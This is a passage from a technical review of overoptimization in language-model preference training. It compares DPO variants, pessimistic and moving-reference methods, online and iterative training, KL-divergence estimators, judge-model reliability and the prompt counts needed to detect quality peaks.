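Generating text takes more compute, since every member must process each token. Exact rejection sampling was impractical after several epochs because the members agreed so rarely that the sampler often reached its limit of about 16 attempts. Evaluating Llama on AlpacaEval 2 with exact sampling then took about 80 hours on one type of GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-level version.

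PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, because its policy is only a rule for combining the members. This makes it unsuitable if developers want to continue training the resulting model, so Barla and colleagues recommend it as the last step of a training pipeline.

### Caution through explicit rewards

Fisch and colleagues return to an explicit reward model but keep the offline training loop. They first fit the reward model to the preference data and score the training responses once, in advance. They then train the policy so that its implicit rewards reproduce the gaps between those scores. For two responses y₁ and y₂, the loss is

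(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) − βm)²,

where r̂ is the explicit reward and m is the log-ratio of y₁ minus that of y₂. If the scores differ by 2, the target margin at β = 0.1 is 20. The target is finite even if every rater preferred the same response, provided that the reward model's scores are finite. The distillation step needs no preference labels, so developers can also use unlabeled pairs. Fisch and colleagues prove that the loss leads to the same policy as RLHF if the pairs are diverse enough. With too few pairs, however, it still leaves the probability of other responses undetermined, as DPO does.

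Distillation also copies any errors in the reward model. The pessimistic version therefore uses a family of reward models that are reasonably consistent with the data, and maximizes the policy's improvement under the least favorable one. In practice, this adds a KL term to the distillation loss. In the experiments, distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data, especially in its pessimistic form. This supports using several reward models when the labels may be misleading, although at least one of them must approximate the true reward well.

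Cen, Mei and colleagues proposed value-incentivized preference optimization in 2024. Its offline version applies caution while fitting the reward. Among rewards that explain the preference data about equally well, it favors those under which even the best policy would score poorly. Expressing the reward as DPO's implicit reward turns this bias into a supervised loss added to the DPO loss, much like that of Liu and colleagues. The online version reverses the sign of the added term, so that the policy explores responses that might be good.

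This method's theoretical guarantees are less clear than those of χPO. Huang and colleagues group it with other methods that combine DPO with a supervised loss and whose single-policy guarantees need a convex set of policies. Barla and colleagues point out that its bound still contains a factor for all-policy coverage.

### A claim that conservative training backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that cautious offline training can worsen reward hacking if online training follows. They trained Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback using DPO with β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each resulting model online on GSM8K mathematics problems. The online reward was the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, also trained on UltraFeedback. They measured true quality as the share of correct answers.

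They measure damage by dividing the reward and the accuracy each by its starting value, subtracting the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and summing the positive differences over the run. The damage was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

Three values in increasing order are weak evidence. If β had no effect, this order would occur by chance one time in six, so the claimed significance of p < 0.05 is impossible with three points. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also derive a recommended β of 1.08 by fitting a curve with three free constants to these points, though they acknowledge that such a curve fits any three points exactly.

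The measure itself is a more serious problem. The difference was negative for most of the training, meaning that accuracy had grown more than the reward, each relative to its starting value. Sahoo and colleagues read this as the reward overestimating performance, but their formula implies the reverse. At the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero and the formula then divides by a constant of about 0.0000001. A later accuracy of 36% would produce a value of this size. If so, every step with a correct answer would count as zero damage, which could explain the low total for this run.

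The design also does not isolate offline training, because the strength of the online penalty depended on the same β. The proposed mechanism has little support either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied and so easier to exploit, but in their proof, entropy rises with β instead of falling. Measured entropy was almost the same in all three models (0.81 to 0.82). Disagreement between the reward models increased with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but again over only three points.

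Even if this result were reliable, we could infer little from it about χPO or PEPO, because a high β in DPO discourages every change from the reference model, including changes that the data support well, while pessimistic methods try to discourage only the uncertain ones. A useful test would be to start online training from DPO, χPO and PEPO-style policies, use the same online penalty for all of them, and report reward and accuracy separately over several seeds.

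## Updating the reference model and collecting fresh responses

Developers can also keep the preference loss unchanged and instead update the reference model during training, or train on new responses generated by the policy.

### Letting the reference model follow the policy

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) update the reference model during training. They apply this to DPO, IPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which scores each response as good or bad on its own instead of comparing two. The resulting methods are TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO, where TR stands for trust region, a term for methods that keep each step close to the current solution.

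A soft update moves the reference model's weights θ_ref a fraction α of the way toward the policy's weights θ after every training step:

θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref.

A hard update copies the policy into the reference model every k steps:

θ_ref ← θ.

Updating the reference model changes the gradient because every margin in the loss is measured relative to it. Suppose a pair has a margin of 40 at β = 0.05, so the sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient has fallen from 0.50 to 0.12. A hard update makes the reference model identical to the policy, which returns the margin to zero and the factor to 0.50. The curvature of the loss also recovers. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that once preferred responses start to lose probability, a flat loss makes the decline hard to reverse, and that resetting the reference model prevents training from getting stuck.

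This explanation is doubtful. In their DPO and TR-DPO runs at β = 0.05, the average sigmoid factor stayed roughly between 0.43 and 0.52, where the curvature is close to its maximum, although individual pairs could have had much smaller factors. IPO also gained at least as much as DPO from a moving reference, even though the curvature of IPO's loss is the same at every margin.

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained with α = 0.8 or k = 32.

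| Method | Base model: fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates | Instruction-tuned model: fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

The gains for DPO and IPO on the base model are large. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from earlier published work and tried eight values of α and five of k on the same benchmark. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, TR-DPO scored slightly below DPO.

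Results on Pythia models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters were less consistent. With GPT-4 as the judge, the moving-reference version won more often than it lost in 25 of 36 comparisons. Some of these wins are hard to attribute to the method. The summarization data contain 73,396 pairs, which gives about 573 training steps at the reported batch size of 128. With k = 512, the reference model therefore changed only once, about 60 steps before training ended, when the learning rate had almost decayed to zero.

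### Does a moving reference allow too much drift?

One objection to updating the reference model is that it no longer keeps the policy near its starting point. If training reached DPO's ideal policy before each hard update, every stretch between updates would multiply a response's probability by exp(r/β), before normalization. After n stretches, the effect would be the same as dividing β by n. The Llama runs had about 15 stretches, but real training stops far short of the ideal policy in each one, so the actual effect is smaller. Hard updates also remove IPO's finite limit, because the margin it targets is measured from zero again after each update.

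Gorbatovski and colleagues accept that their methods can drift farther, but argue that drift is harmless if quality improves. To test this, they trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data at several values of β. GPT-4 rated responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. At low KL divergence, methods with fixed and moving references received similar ratings. At higher KL divergence, ratings for the standard methods fell earlier, while the moving-reference versions reached a higher peak and scored better at the same KL. Lowering β in the standard methods did not match these results.

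The results at equal KL suggest that a moving reference does more than weaken the penalty. Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared TR-DPO at β = 0.03 with DPO at β = 0.01, and the two ended at about the same KL divergence. Both the preferred and the rejected responses kept higher probabilities under TR-DPO than under DPO, so TR-DPO likely moved less probability to responses outside the data. This evidence comes from one model size and a small set of prompts.

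Even with a moving reference, though, the loss still allows probability to shift to unseen responses. If such a shift has already happened, the next update makes it part of the reference. Updating too often also caused failures. On the dialogue data with k = 64, TR-DPO lost to DPO in 51.0% of comparisons and won 29.6%, while TR-KTO lost 88.0% and won 2.6%. In the Llama experiments, training became unstable at α = 0.9 or when k was below 16.

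### Online DPO with a judge model

Sampling new responses addresses the missing information more directly, because a judge can reject bad responses that the original data never included.

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collect fresh responses at every training step. The current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a larger language model picks the better one, and they train the policy for one step on the standard DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. They treat the two responses as fixed data when computing the gradient, so the method needs neither a reward model nor a reinforcement learning algorithm.

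"Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback" trained the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, using a large version of PaLM 2 to label preferences. A different model, Gemini Pro, measured win rates on Reddit summaries, which reduces the risk of rewarding the labeler's mistakes. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply around step 3,500, while online DPO's kept rising. At 128 pairs per step, the offline run had processed about 450,000 pairs by then, several times the number in the dataset. Ordinary overfitting may therefore explain part of its decline.

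Human raters then compared the best online and offline models, so the offline model's late decline does not account for these results.

| Task and loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

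The online models' advantage is large for all three losses. But the offline models learned from human labels and the online models from a strong language model's labels, so the experiment changed the labeler as well as the responses. Tang and colleagues' controlled IPO experiments are better evidence for the effect of fresh responses alone.

Online methods collect fresh responses but usually keep a fixed reference model. *BPO* (2024) also updates the reference, penalizing distance from the model that generated the latest responses. It reports better results than both online and offline methods with a fixed reference.

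### HyPO uses new responses without labeling them

HyPO, the method of Song and colleagues, learns preferences only from the recorded pairs. It also samples new responses from the policy, but uses them only to estimate and penalize the reverse KL divergence. The loss is

L_DPO + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

To reduce the KL term, the algorithm multiplies the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability by log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which it treats as a constant. If a sampled response is e² times as likely as under the reference model, this log-ratio is 2, so the update lowers the response's probability. If the response is less likely than under the reference model, the log-ratio is negative and the update raises its probability.

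This fixes the lack of control over unseen responses shown by the coverage theorems. In the earlier example with an unjudged third response, the added term makes the reference model the only remaining optimum.

Song and colleagues trained Pythia models for one epoch on Reddit summaries, using three random seeds.

| Measure | 1.4B, DPO | 1.4B, HyPO | 2.8B, DPO | 2.8B, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate judged by GPT-4 | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.4% | 50.5% |
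| KL divergence from the reference | 44.9 | 27.1 | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and drifted less, though a larger β in DPO might have achieved some of this. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 30.7% against DPO's 28.4%.

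In a five-epoch run, HyPO kept the KL divergence below DPO's, but Song and colleagues do not report how quality changed. The KL term slows drift toward good unseen responses as much as toward bad ones.

### Repeated rounds and the return of a proxy

Sampling and labeling responses at every step is slow, so developers often use iterative DPO, which collects new preference pairs in rounds. The reference model can stay fixed or be replaced by the previous round's policy.

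The gains usually shrink after a few rounds. In *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), three rounds of DPO raised a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 33.4% to 40.0%, then 42.2%, then 42.4%. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a decline in the third round, both when the policy's implicit reward labeled the new pairs and when a language model judged them. With the language model as judge, one Llama 3 model scored 20.3%, 21.8% and then 16.9%.

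A plateau can have causes other than overoptimization. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) points out that as a model improves, many training problems become too easy, while it never produces a correct solution to the hardest ones to pair with a wrong one. Adding new problems in each round gave steady improvement over five rounds. The bootstrapping experiments reused the same prompts, which may also have contributed to their decline.

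Overoptimization becomes a risk again because the labeler is only a proxy for human preferences. Fresh sampling can expose a policy's mistakes, but it also lets the policy find responses that the labeler overrates. A reward model fitted to old responses can become less accurate as the policy changes, as it did in Tang and colleagues' experiments. A general-purpose judge has biases too. When Guo and colleagues instructed a judge to favor shorter responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. A policy could learn a judge's unintended biases in the same way.

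In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that refitting the reward model in each round made overoptimization milder, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and overoptimization never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. These experiments used RLHF, so they are only indirect evidence about iterative DPO.

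*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) finds that DPO with unreliable labels needs very strong regularization to avoid overoptimization, but this regularization prevents the larger updates needed to improve a weak starting model.

### When repeated training oscillates or collapses

Repeated rounds can behave badly even if the labels are perfectly accurate. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyzes repeated IPO on a single prompt with a finite list of responses. Let c measure how closely the reference follows the policy, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (always the latest policy), and let f be the share of responses sampled from the latest policy. The rest come from a fixed distribution, much like the regularized sampling in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. If τ is IPO's KL coefficient, each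 round gives

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y)^c · π_ref(y)^(1−c) · exp(w(y)/τ),

where w(y) is the probability that raters prefer y to a sampled response.

If the policy settles down, π_new equals π_old, and solving for it gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( w(y) / (τ(1 − c)) ).

In the long run, a moving reference therefore acts like a KL coefficient of τ(1 − c), which is only 0.01 when τ = 0.1 and c = 0.9. If one response wins 10 percentage points more often than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, compared with e, or about 2.7, when the reference stays fixed.

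The policy may never settle if preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + a, and both the original reference and the fixed sampling distribution are uniform. The balanced policy is then unstable, and nearby policies keep oscillating around it, if

c² + a²f²/(3τ²) > 1.

For a = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, a fixed reference leads to oscillation when more than 58% of the responses are fresh. With c = 0.9, the limit is 25%, and if the reference is always the latest policy, any fresh share is enough. The paper also proves that, for any preferences, the policy converges if

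c + f‖A‖/(2τ) < 1,

where A holds the pairwise win probabilities minus ½, and ‖A‖ is its largest singular value. This condition is cautious. In the same cycle with a fixed reference, it guarantees convergence only up to a fresh share of about 38%.

Without cycles, the policy can collapse onto one response if preferences follow a consistent ranking and a wider gap in rank never weakens the preference. If c = 1, the policy's entropy eventually falls toward zero. If c is below 1, some variety remains, but the top response can still take nearly all the probability when f/(τ(1 − c)) is large. A similar analysis of DPO gives the same qualitative results.

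The accompanying experiments calculated these updates for 3,000 rounds without training language models. They used preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, with four responses per prompt. Raising c or f/τ increased oscillation in 118 cases with cyclic preferences and concentration in 4,924 cases where preferences ranked the responses consistently. The cycles arose partly because the setup compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness.

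Collapse in this model is a loss of variety rather than overoptimization, because the policy concentrates on the response that raters truly prefer. With an inaccurate judge, the same process would instead concentrate the policy on the response the judge ranks highest.

### Merging models from earlier rounds

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, try to keep errors from one round from becoming the reference for the next. Their method averages the weights of all the policies so far:

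θ_ref = a₀θ₀ + a₁θ₁ + … + a_tθ_t,

where the coefficients are nonnegative and sum to one. It learns the coefficients by making the merged model favor preferred responses over rejected ones, while the policies themselves stay frozen. An added entropy term keeps the merged model from relying on a single policy.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used a reward model to label the new responses, then randomly reversed some of the labels. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned model, judged by GPT-4.1-nano. The two methods are identical in the first round.

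| Share of labels reversed | Round 1, both methods | Round 2, iterative DPO | Round 3, iterative DPO | Round 2, TPMM-DPO | Round 3, TPMM-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

Iterative DPO declined in the third round only when some labels were wrong, so incorrect labels seem to matter more here than repetition. With 10% of labels wrong, the drop was small for a test of about 1,000 prompts, but the win rate on prompts from another dataset fell further, from 57.4% to 51.1%. Merging in TPMM-DPO prevented the decline at moderate noise levels, but TPMM-DPO also deteriorated at 70%, where most labels were wrong.

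Learning the coefficients also helped. With 10% of labels reversed, a plain average of the models reached 63.7% in the third round, compared with 68.4% for the learned average. Fu and Xue also report higher "gold" rewards for their method, but the reward model that assigns them also labeled the training pairs, so the GPT-4.1-nano win rates are more independent evidence.

The experiment lacks a version of iterative DPO that keeps the original fine-tuned model as the reference in every round, so the benefit could come from merging or just from staying closer to the starting point. Random label reversals are also easier to average out than a real judge's mistakes. If a judge favors long answers in every round, all the merged models may have learned the same preference.

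## Measuring drift and quality during a training run

To detect overoptimization, developers need to measure, at successive checkpoints, how far the policy has drifted from the reference model and how good its responses are. Offline training provides neither measurement, because it never samples responses from the policy.

### Estimating the KL divergence

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so developers estimate it from samples. The policy writes one response to each of N held-out prompts, and both models then compute the probability of every token in it. The estimate is

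KL ≈ (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t log[ π(token t of response i) / π_ref(token t of response i) ],

where each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The inner sum gives the log-ratio of a whole response, and the outer sum averages over prompts.

To estimate KL, the policy must sample tokens from its unmodified probabilities (temperature 1). Rafailov and colleagues did this, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. Barla and colleagues instead judged quality on greedy responses, which are unsuitable for estimating KL. Suppose the policy gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.193 nats, but greedy decoding always picks A, so the estimate would be A's log-ratio, 0.470.

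Random sampling gives the right answer on average, but single samples vary widely. In this example, B has a log-ratio of −0.916, so a small sample can even produce a negative estimate. Other estimators reduce this noise. The table compares the four that *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists, where z is the ratio π/π_ref.

| Estimator | Value if the sample is A | Value if it is B | Average | Standard deviation |
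|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: log z | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| Squared: ½(log z)² | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| Corrected: log z + 1/z − 1 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |
| Full vocabulary: exact sum over tokens | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |

The squared estimator is the least noisy of the three that use only the sampled token, but it is biased. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that its error was lower than the plain estimator's in small samples and higher in large ones. In the example above, the plain estimator becomes more accurate after about 700 samples.

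The corrected estimator adds 1/z − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's samples and partly cancels the noise in log z. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that practitioners often prefer it for its lower variance. This advantage can disappear when the policy drifts far. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.999, the KL divergence is 0.69, but B now has a corrected value of 493. In 77% of 256-token samples, B never appears and the estimate is only 0.19.

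In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) observed this problem in a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation.

| Estimator | One response per prompt | Ten responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
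| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Corrected | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Corrected, with the best weight on the correction | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Full vocabulary at each position | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The corrected estimator did worst because the policy occasionally generated a negative review to which the reference model assigned a far higher probability than the policy did. Amini and colleagues attribute the estimator's low average to numerical instability, though missing the rarest samples would have the same effect. They applied the correction to whole responses. Applying it to each token separately should give less erratic estimates, because the ratio for a response is the product of its tokens' ratios.

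Their estimator, in the last row, samples a response but computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position. This removes the noise from the choice of each next token, although the estimate still depends on the sampled text before it. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than the plain estimator. With one response per prompt, it improved the estimate about as much as doubling the number of samples would. It needs no extra passes through the models, since they compute these distributions anyway, but the software must process the whole vocabulary at each position.

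An estimator that measures drift well can still be a poor training penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that adding the corrected estimator to a loss gives a biased gradient. This bias affects methods such as HyPO that penalize KL directly, but not the monitoring of an ordinary DPO run.

### Per-token figures and the direction of the divergence

Summing over tokens gives the KL divergence per response, which is the quantity used in the curve fits. Some researchers divide by the number of tokens instead. A divergence of 0.2 nats per token means 8 nats for a 40-token summary but 80 nats for a 400-token reply. Kruzhilov's per-token values near 1 therefore can't be compared directly with the values of 27 to 69 that Song and colleagues report.

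DPO often makes responses longer, which can increase drift per response even when drift per token stays the same. If average length doubles from 40 to 80 tokens at a constant 0.2 nats per token, the per-response figure doubles from 8 to 16 nats. Reporting both figures along with the average length shows how much of the increase comes from longer responses.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. In the example where the policy gives A a probability of 0.999, the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's samples, is 0.69, while the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's samples, is 2.76. If B's probability fell further toward zero, the forward KL would grow without limit, but the reverse KL would never exceed 0.693. Forward KL is therefore more sensitive to responses the policy has stopped generating, while reverse KL is more sensitive to new responses to which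 the reference model gave low probability. Reverse KL is usually more relevant to overoptimization, which concerns what the policy now generates.

### Why log-ratios on the training pairs do not measure drift

Training already computes the log-ratios of the recorded responses, so it is tempting to use them as a free measure of drift. If μ is the distribution that produced these responses, their average log-ratio is

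average of log(π/π_ref) = KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π).

The average log-ratio of policy to reference model probabilities, taken over responses drawn from a distribution μ, shows whether the policy has moved closer to that data than the reference model was. It equals the reverse KL only if μ is the policy, and the negative of the forward KL only if μ is the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues relied on the second case when they estimated forward KL from preferred responses.

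In the earlier example with an unjudged third response, one policy lowers the probability of each of the two recorded responses from 0.333 to 0.005. The average log-ratio on those two responses is −4.2, although the policy's reverse KL is 1.04. The corrected estimator gives 61.5, which is even further off. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a machine-learning library, notes that on tokens that weren't sampled from the policy, this formula still gives a nonnegative number but no longer estimates either KL divergence.

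The log-ratios on the preference pairs can also understate drift, because they stay at zero if training only moves probability between responses outside those pairs.

### Loss and accuracy as predictors of quality

In the Pythia runs, the preference loss predicted quality about as poorly as the implicit reward's accuracy on recorded pairs did. Rafailov and colleagues found that checkpoints with a lower loss did not reliably have higher win rates. They contrast this with pretraining and instruction tuning, where a lower loss usually means a better model.

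*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that a measure of quality should account for both which responses raters prefer and how often the model would write them. Accuracy on recorded pairs leaves out the second part, so a policy can score perfectly by correctly ranking responses it would almost never produce. The paper proves that, when only preference data are available, win rates (defined fairly broadly) are the only measures that meet both requirements.

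Another kind of accuracy measures how often the policy makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one, without comparing either with the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that minimizing the DPO loss guarantees high accuracy of this kind only under strict conditions, including that the reference model already ranks the pairs correctly. The paper uses this accuracy to study how the algorithms work and doesn't recommend it as a measure of quality.

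Barla and colleagues found that stopping at the lowest validation loss picked a worse checkpoint in their DPO runs on UltraFeedback. Checkpoints with a higher validation loss tended to have better win rates.

Validation loss can rise without the policy getting worse at ranking. Suppose the policy ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and βm has the same absolute value for every pair. When that value is 1, the average DPO loss is 0.61. If training increases it to 3 without changing the ranking accuracy, the loss rises to 0.95, because the wrongly ranked pairs contribute much more to the loss. Validation loss therefore penalizes overconfidence on the recorded pairs, and this overconfidence may begin before the quality of the policy's own responses peaks. The loss can also keep falling after quality has peaked.

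Developers can monitor win rates during training, although Barla and colleagues conclude that they cannot and therefore rule out early stopping. Their own experiment measured the win rate after every epoch. For an 8-billion-parameter model, generating and judging the responses took about half an hour on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours to train a single model for an epoch. Their result is evidence against using validation loss to decide when to stop, but not against early stopping itself.

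### How far to trust a judge model

Judge models are the usual way to measure win rates because they are faster and cheaper than people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. Agreement varies with the task and the human raters' expertise. Judges also tend to favor their own responses and other familiar text.

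Raw agreement overstates how good a judge is, because two raters who guess at random will agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance a judge achieves. If two verdicts are equally common, 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement. Some judges moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so good results on chat do not guarantee the same on a different task.

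Even random mistakes by the judge make overoptimization harder to see. If a judge reverses 20% of verdicts at random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%, and every difference in win rate between checkpoints shrinks by 40%. Detecting the same true difference then takes almost three times as many prompts.

A judge may choose a different winner when the two responses swap places. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports this in 32% of cases with a small Qwen3 judge and in 12% to 15% with stronger MiniMax judges. Repeating a question in the same order doesn't reveal the problem. Two judges in *Reliability without Validity* gave almost the same verdicts on repeated questions but had severe position bias. Randomizing the order stops the bias from favoring one model, but adds noise. Judging every pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie removes this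 noise but requires twice as many judgments.

The two papers report very different length biases in judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added the same harmless padding to responses and measured a verbosity bias of 0.55 for the small judge and about 0.13 for the stronger ones. *Reliability without Validity* used a single set of instructions for comparing pairs and found a bias below 0.011 for all its judges. The tests and judges differ, so both results may be right. The padding test may be more relevant to DPO, because training can reward extra words that add nothing.

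A judge's bias that stays constant throughout a run affects every checkpoint equally, so it doesn't necessarily move the peak in win rate. Length bias is more troublesome because responses often get longer during DPO. If the judge increasingly rewards the extra length while the content gets worse, the measured win rate will peak too late or may never fall.

Length-controlled scores are meant to correct for a judge's preference for longer responses. *Metric Match* (2026) describes AlpacaEval's method as regression-based debiasing. The regression estimates how the difference in length affects the judge's verdicts, then predicts what the win rate would be if the responses had equal length. If a model wins 60% of comparisons and the regression attributes an increase of 0.4 in the log-odds to length, the corrected win rate is about 50%. The correction can be too large if the longer responses contain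 useful detail, and it doesn't address other biases, such as a preference for confident wording.

Judges often make the same mistakes, which limits how much a majority vote improves accuracy. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the beta-binomial formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives only 82%. Judges from different model families may share fewer errors, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a case where a varied panel of small judges agreed more closely with human raters than one large judge did.

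### Other measures of quality

A gold reward model scores each response separately, so it has no position bias, and it can score thousands of responses with little compute. In simulations where the gold model also labeled the training pairs, its score is the true quality by definition. When people labeled the pairs, a held-out reward model only approximates quality, and it may make the same mistakes as the policy if it was trained on similar data.

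Human ratings are the most direct check, and a small number can test whether the judge remains reliable as the policy drifts. *Metric Match* notes that researchers often compare a judge with people on a subset of responses. That subset should include responses from both early and late checkpoints. With 200 comparisons from each, a drop in agreement from 80% to 65% would be clear, but a drop to 75% could easily be chance.

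Task benchmarks have objective answers, so they can reveal lost abilities that a judge overlooks in fluent text, such as mathematics or the use of software tools. However, summaries or conversations can get worse while a mathematics score stays stable, so benchmarks can supplement win rates but not replace them.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even a perfect judge gives a noisy win rate if the number of prompts is small. Without ties, the standard error for a win rate p measured on n prompts is

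√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a win rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 3.1 percentage points at p = 0.5 and n = 256, as in the Pythia runs. For the difference between two checkpoints tested on separate sets of 256 prompts, it is √2 times as large, or 4.4 points, so an observed drop of 5 points could easily be due to chance. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the formula gives 1.8 points at a 50% win rate. Barla and colleagues report errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points, which match the formula because their win rates were well above 50%.

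The table gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, for win rates near 50%. The last column assumes that both checkpoints answer the same prompts and that their results have a 0.5 correlation.

| True difference in win rate | Prompts per checkpoint, separate sets | Prompts, same set for both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 200 |
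| 5 points | 1,570 | 780 |
| 1.5 points | 17,400 | 8,700 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 19,600 |

The last two rows match the shortfalls at twice and at half the peak's KL divergence on the invented curve from the discussion of the Pythia experiments. Locating the peak within that range by comparing checkpoints would take roughly 10,000 to 40,000 prompts. A few hundred prompts are enough to detect a collapse of 10 points or more. The KL divergence is much easier to measure, since Amini and colleagues' plain estimate had an error of about 2% with one response to each of 512 prompts.

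Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts reduces the noise in the difference between their win rates, because variation in prompt difficulty largely cancels. Comparing the two checkpoints' responses directly can reduce it further. This produces one win rate instead of two, so the standard error on 256 prompts is at most 3.1 points. If the judge calls 60% of the comparisons ties and each tie counts as half a win, this maximum falls to 2.0 points.

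Fitting a curve to many checkpoints also reduces the number of prompts needed at each one, but the location of the peak then depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If developers choose the checkpoint with the highest score, that score tends to overstate its quality. For example, if five checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, the highest score will be about 3.6 points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias. More prompts do not reduce the variation between training runs, so a peak located precisely with one random seed may still move when developers repeat the run with another.

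## Preventing degradation in production training pipelines

Developers who publish their recipes protect their models mainly by filtering the preference pairs, limiting the amount of DPO training and testing the trained model on many tasks. Some also change the loss function.

### β and length normalization

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open recipe for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Its developers tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. This method divides each response's log-ratio by the response's token count before multiplying by β. The final runs used β = 5 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the largest model.

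With length normalization, a β of 5 for two 200-token responses equals a β of 0.025 in standard DPO, which is less strict than the common value of 0.1. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open Japanese and English models, gives a β of 0.5 without length normalization, which is 20 times as strict for the same pair. At a margin of 10, the sigmoid factor in the gradient is 0.44 under the first recipe and 0.007 under the second. Developers who copy a β from another recipe therefore need to check whether its loss sums or averages over tokens.

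### Selecting preference pairs

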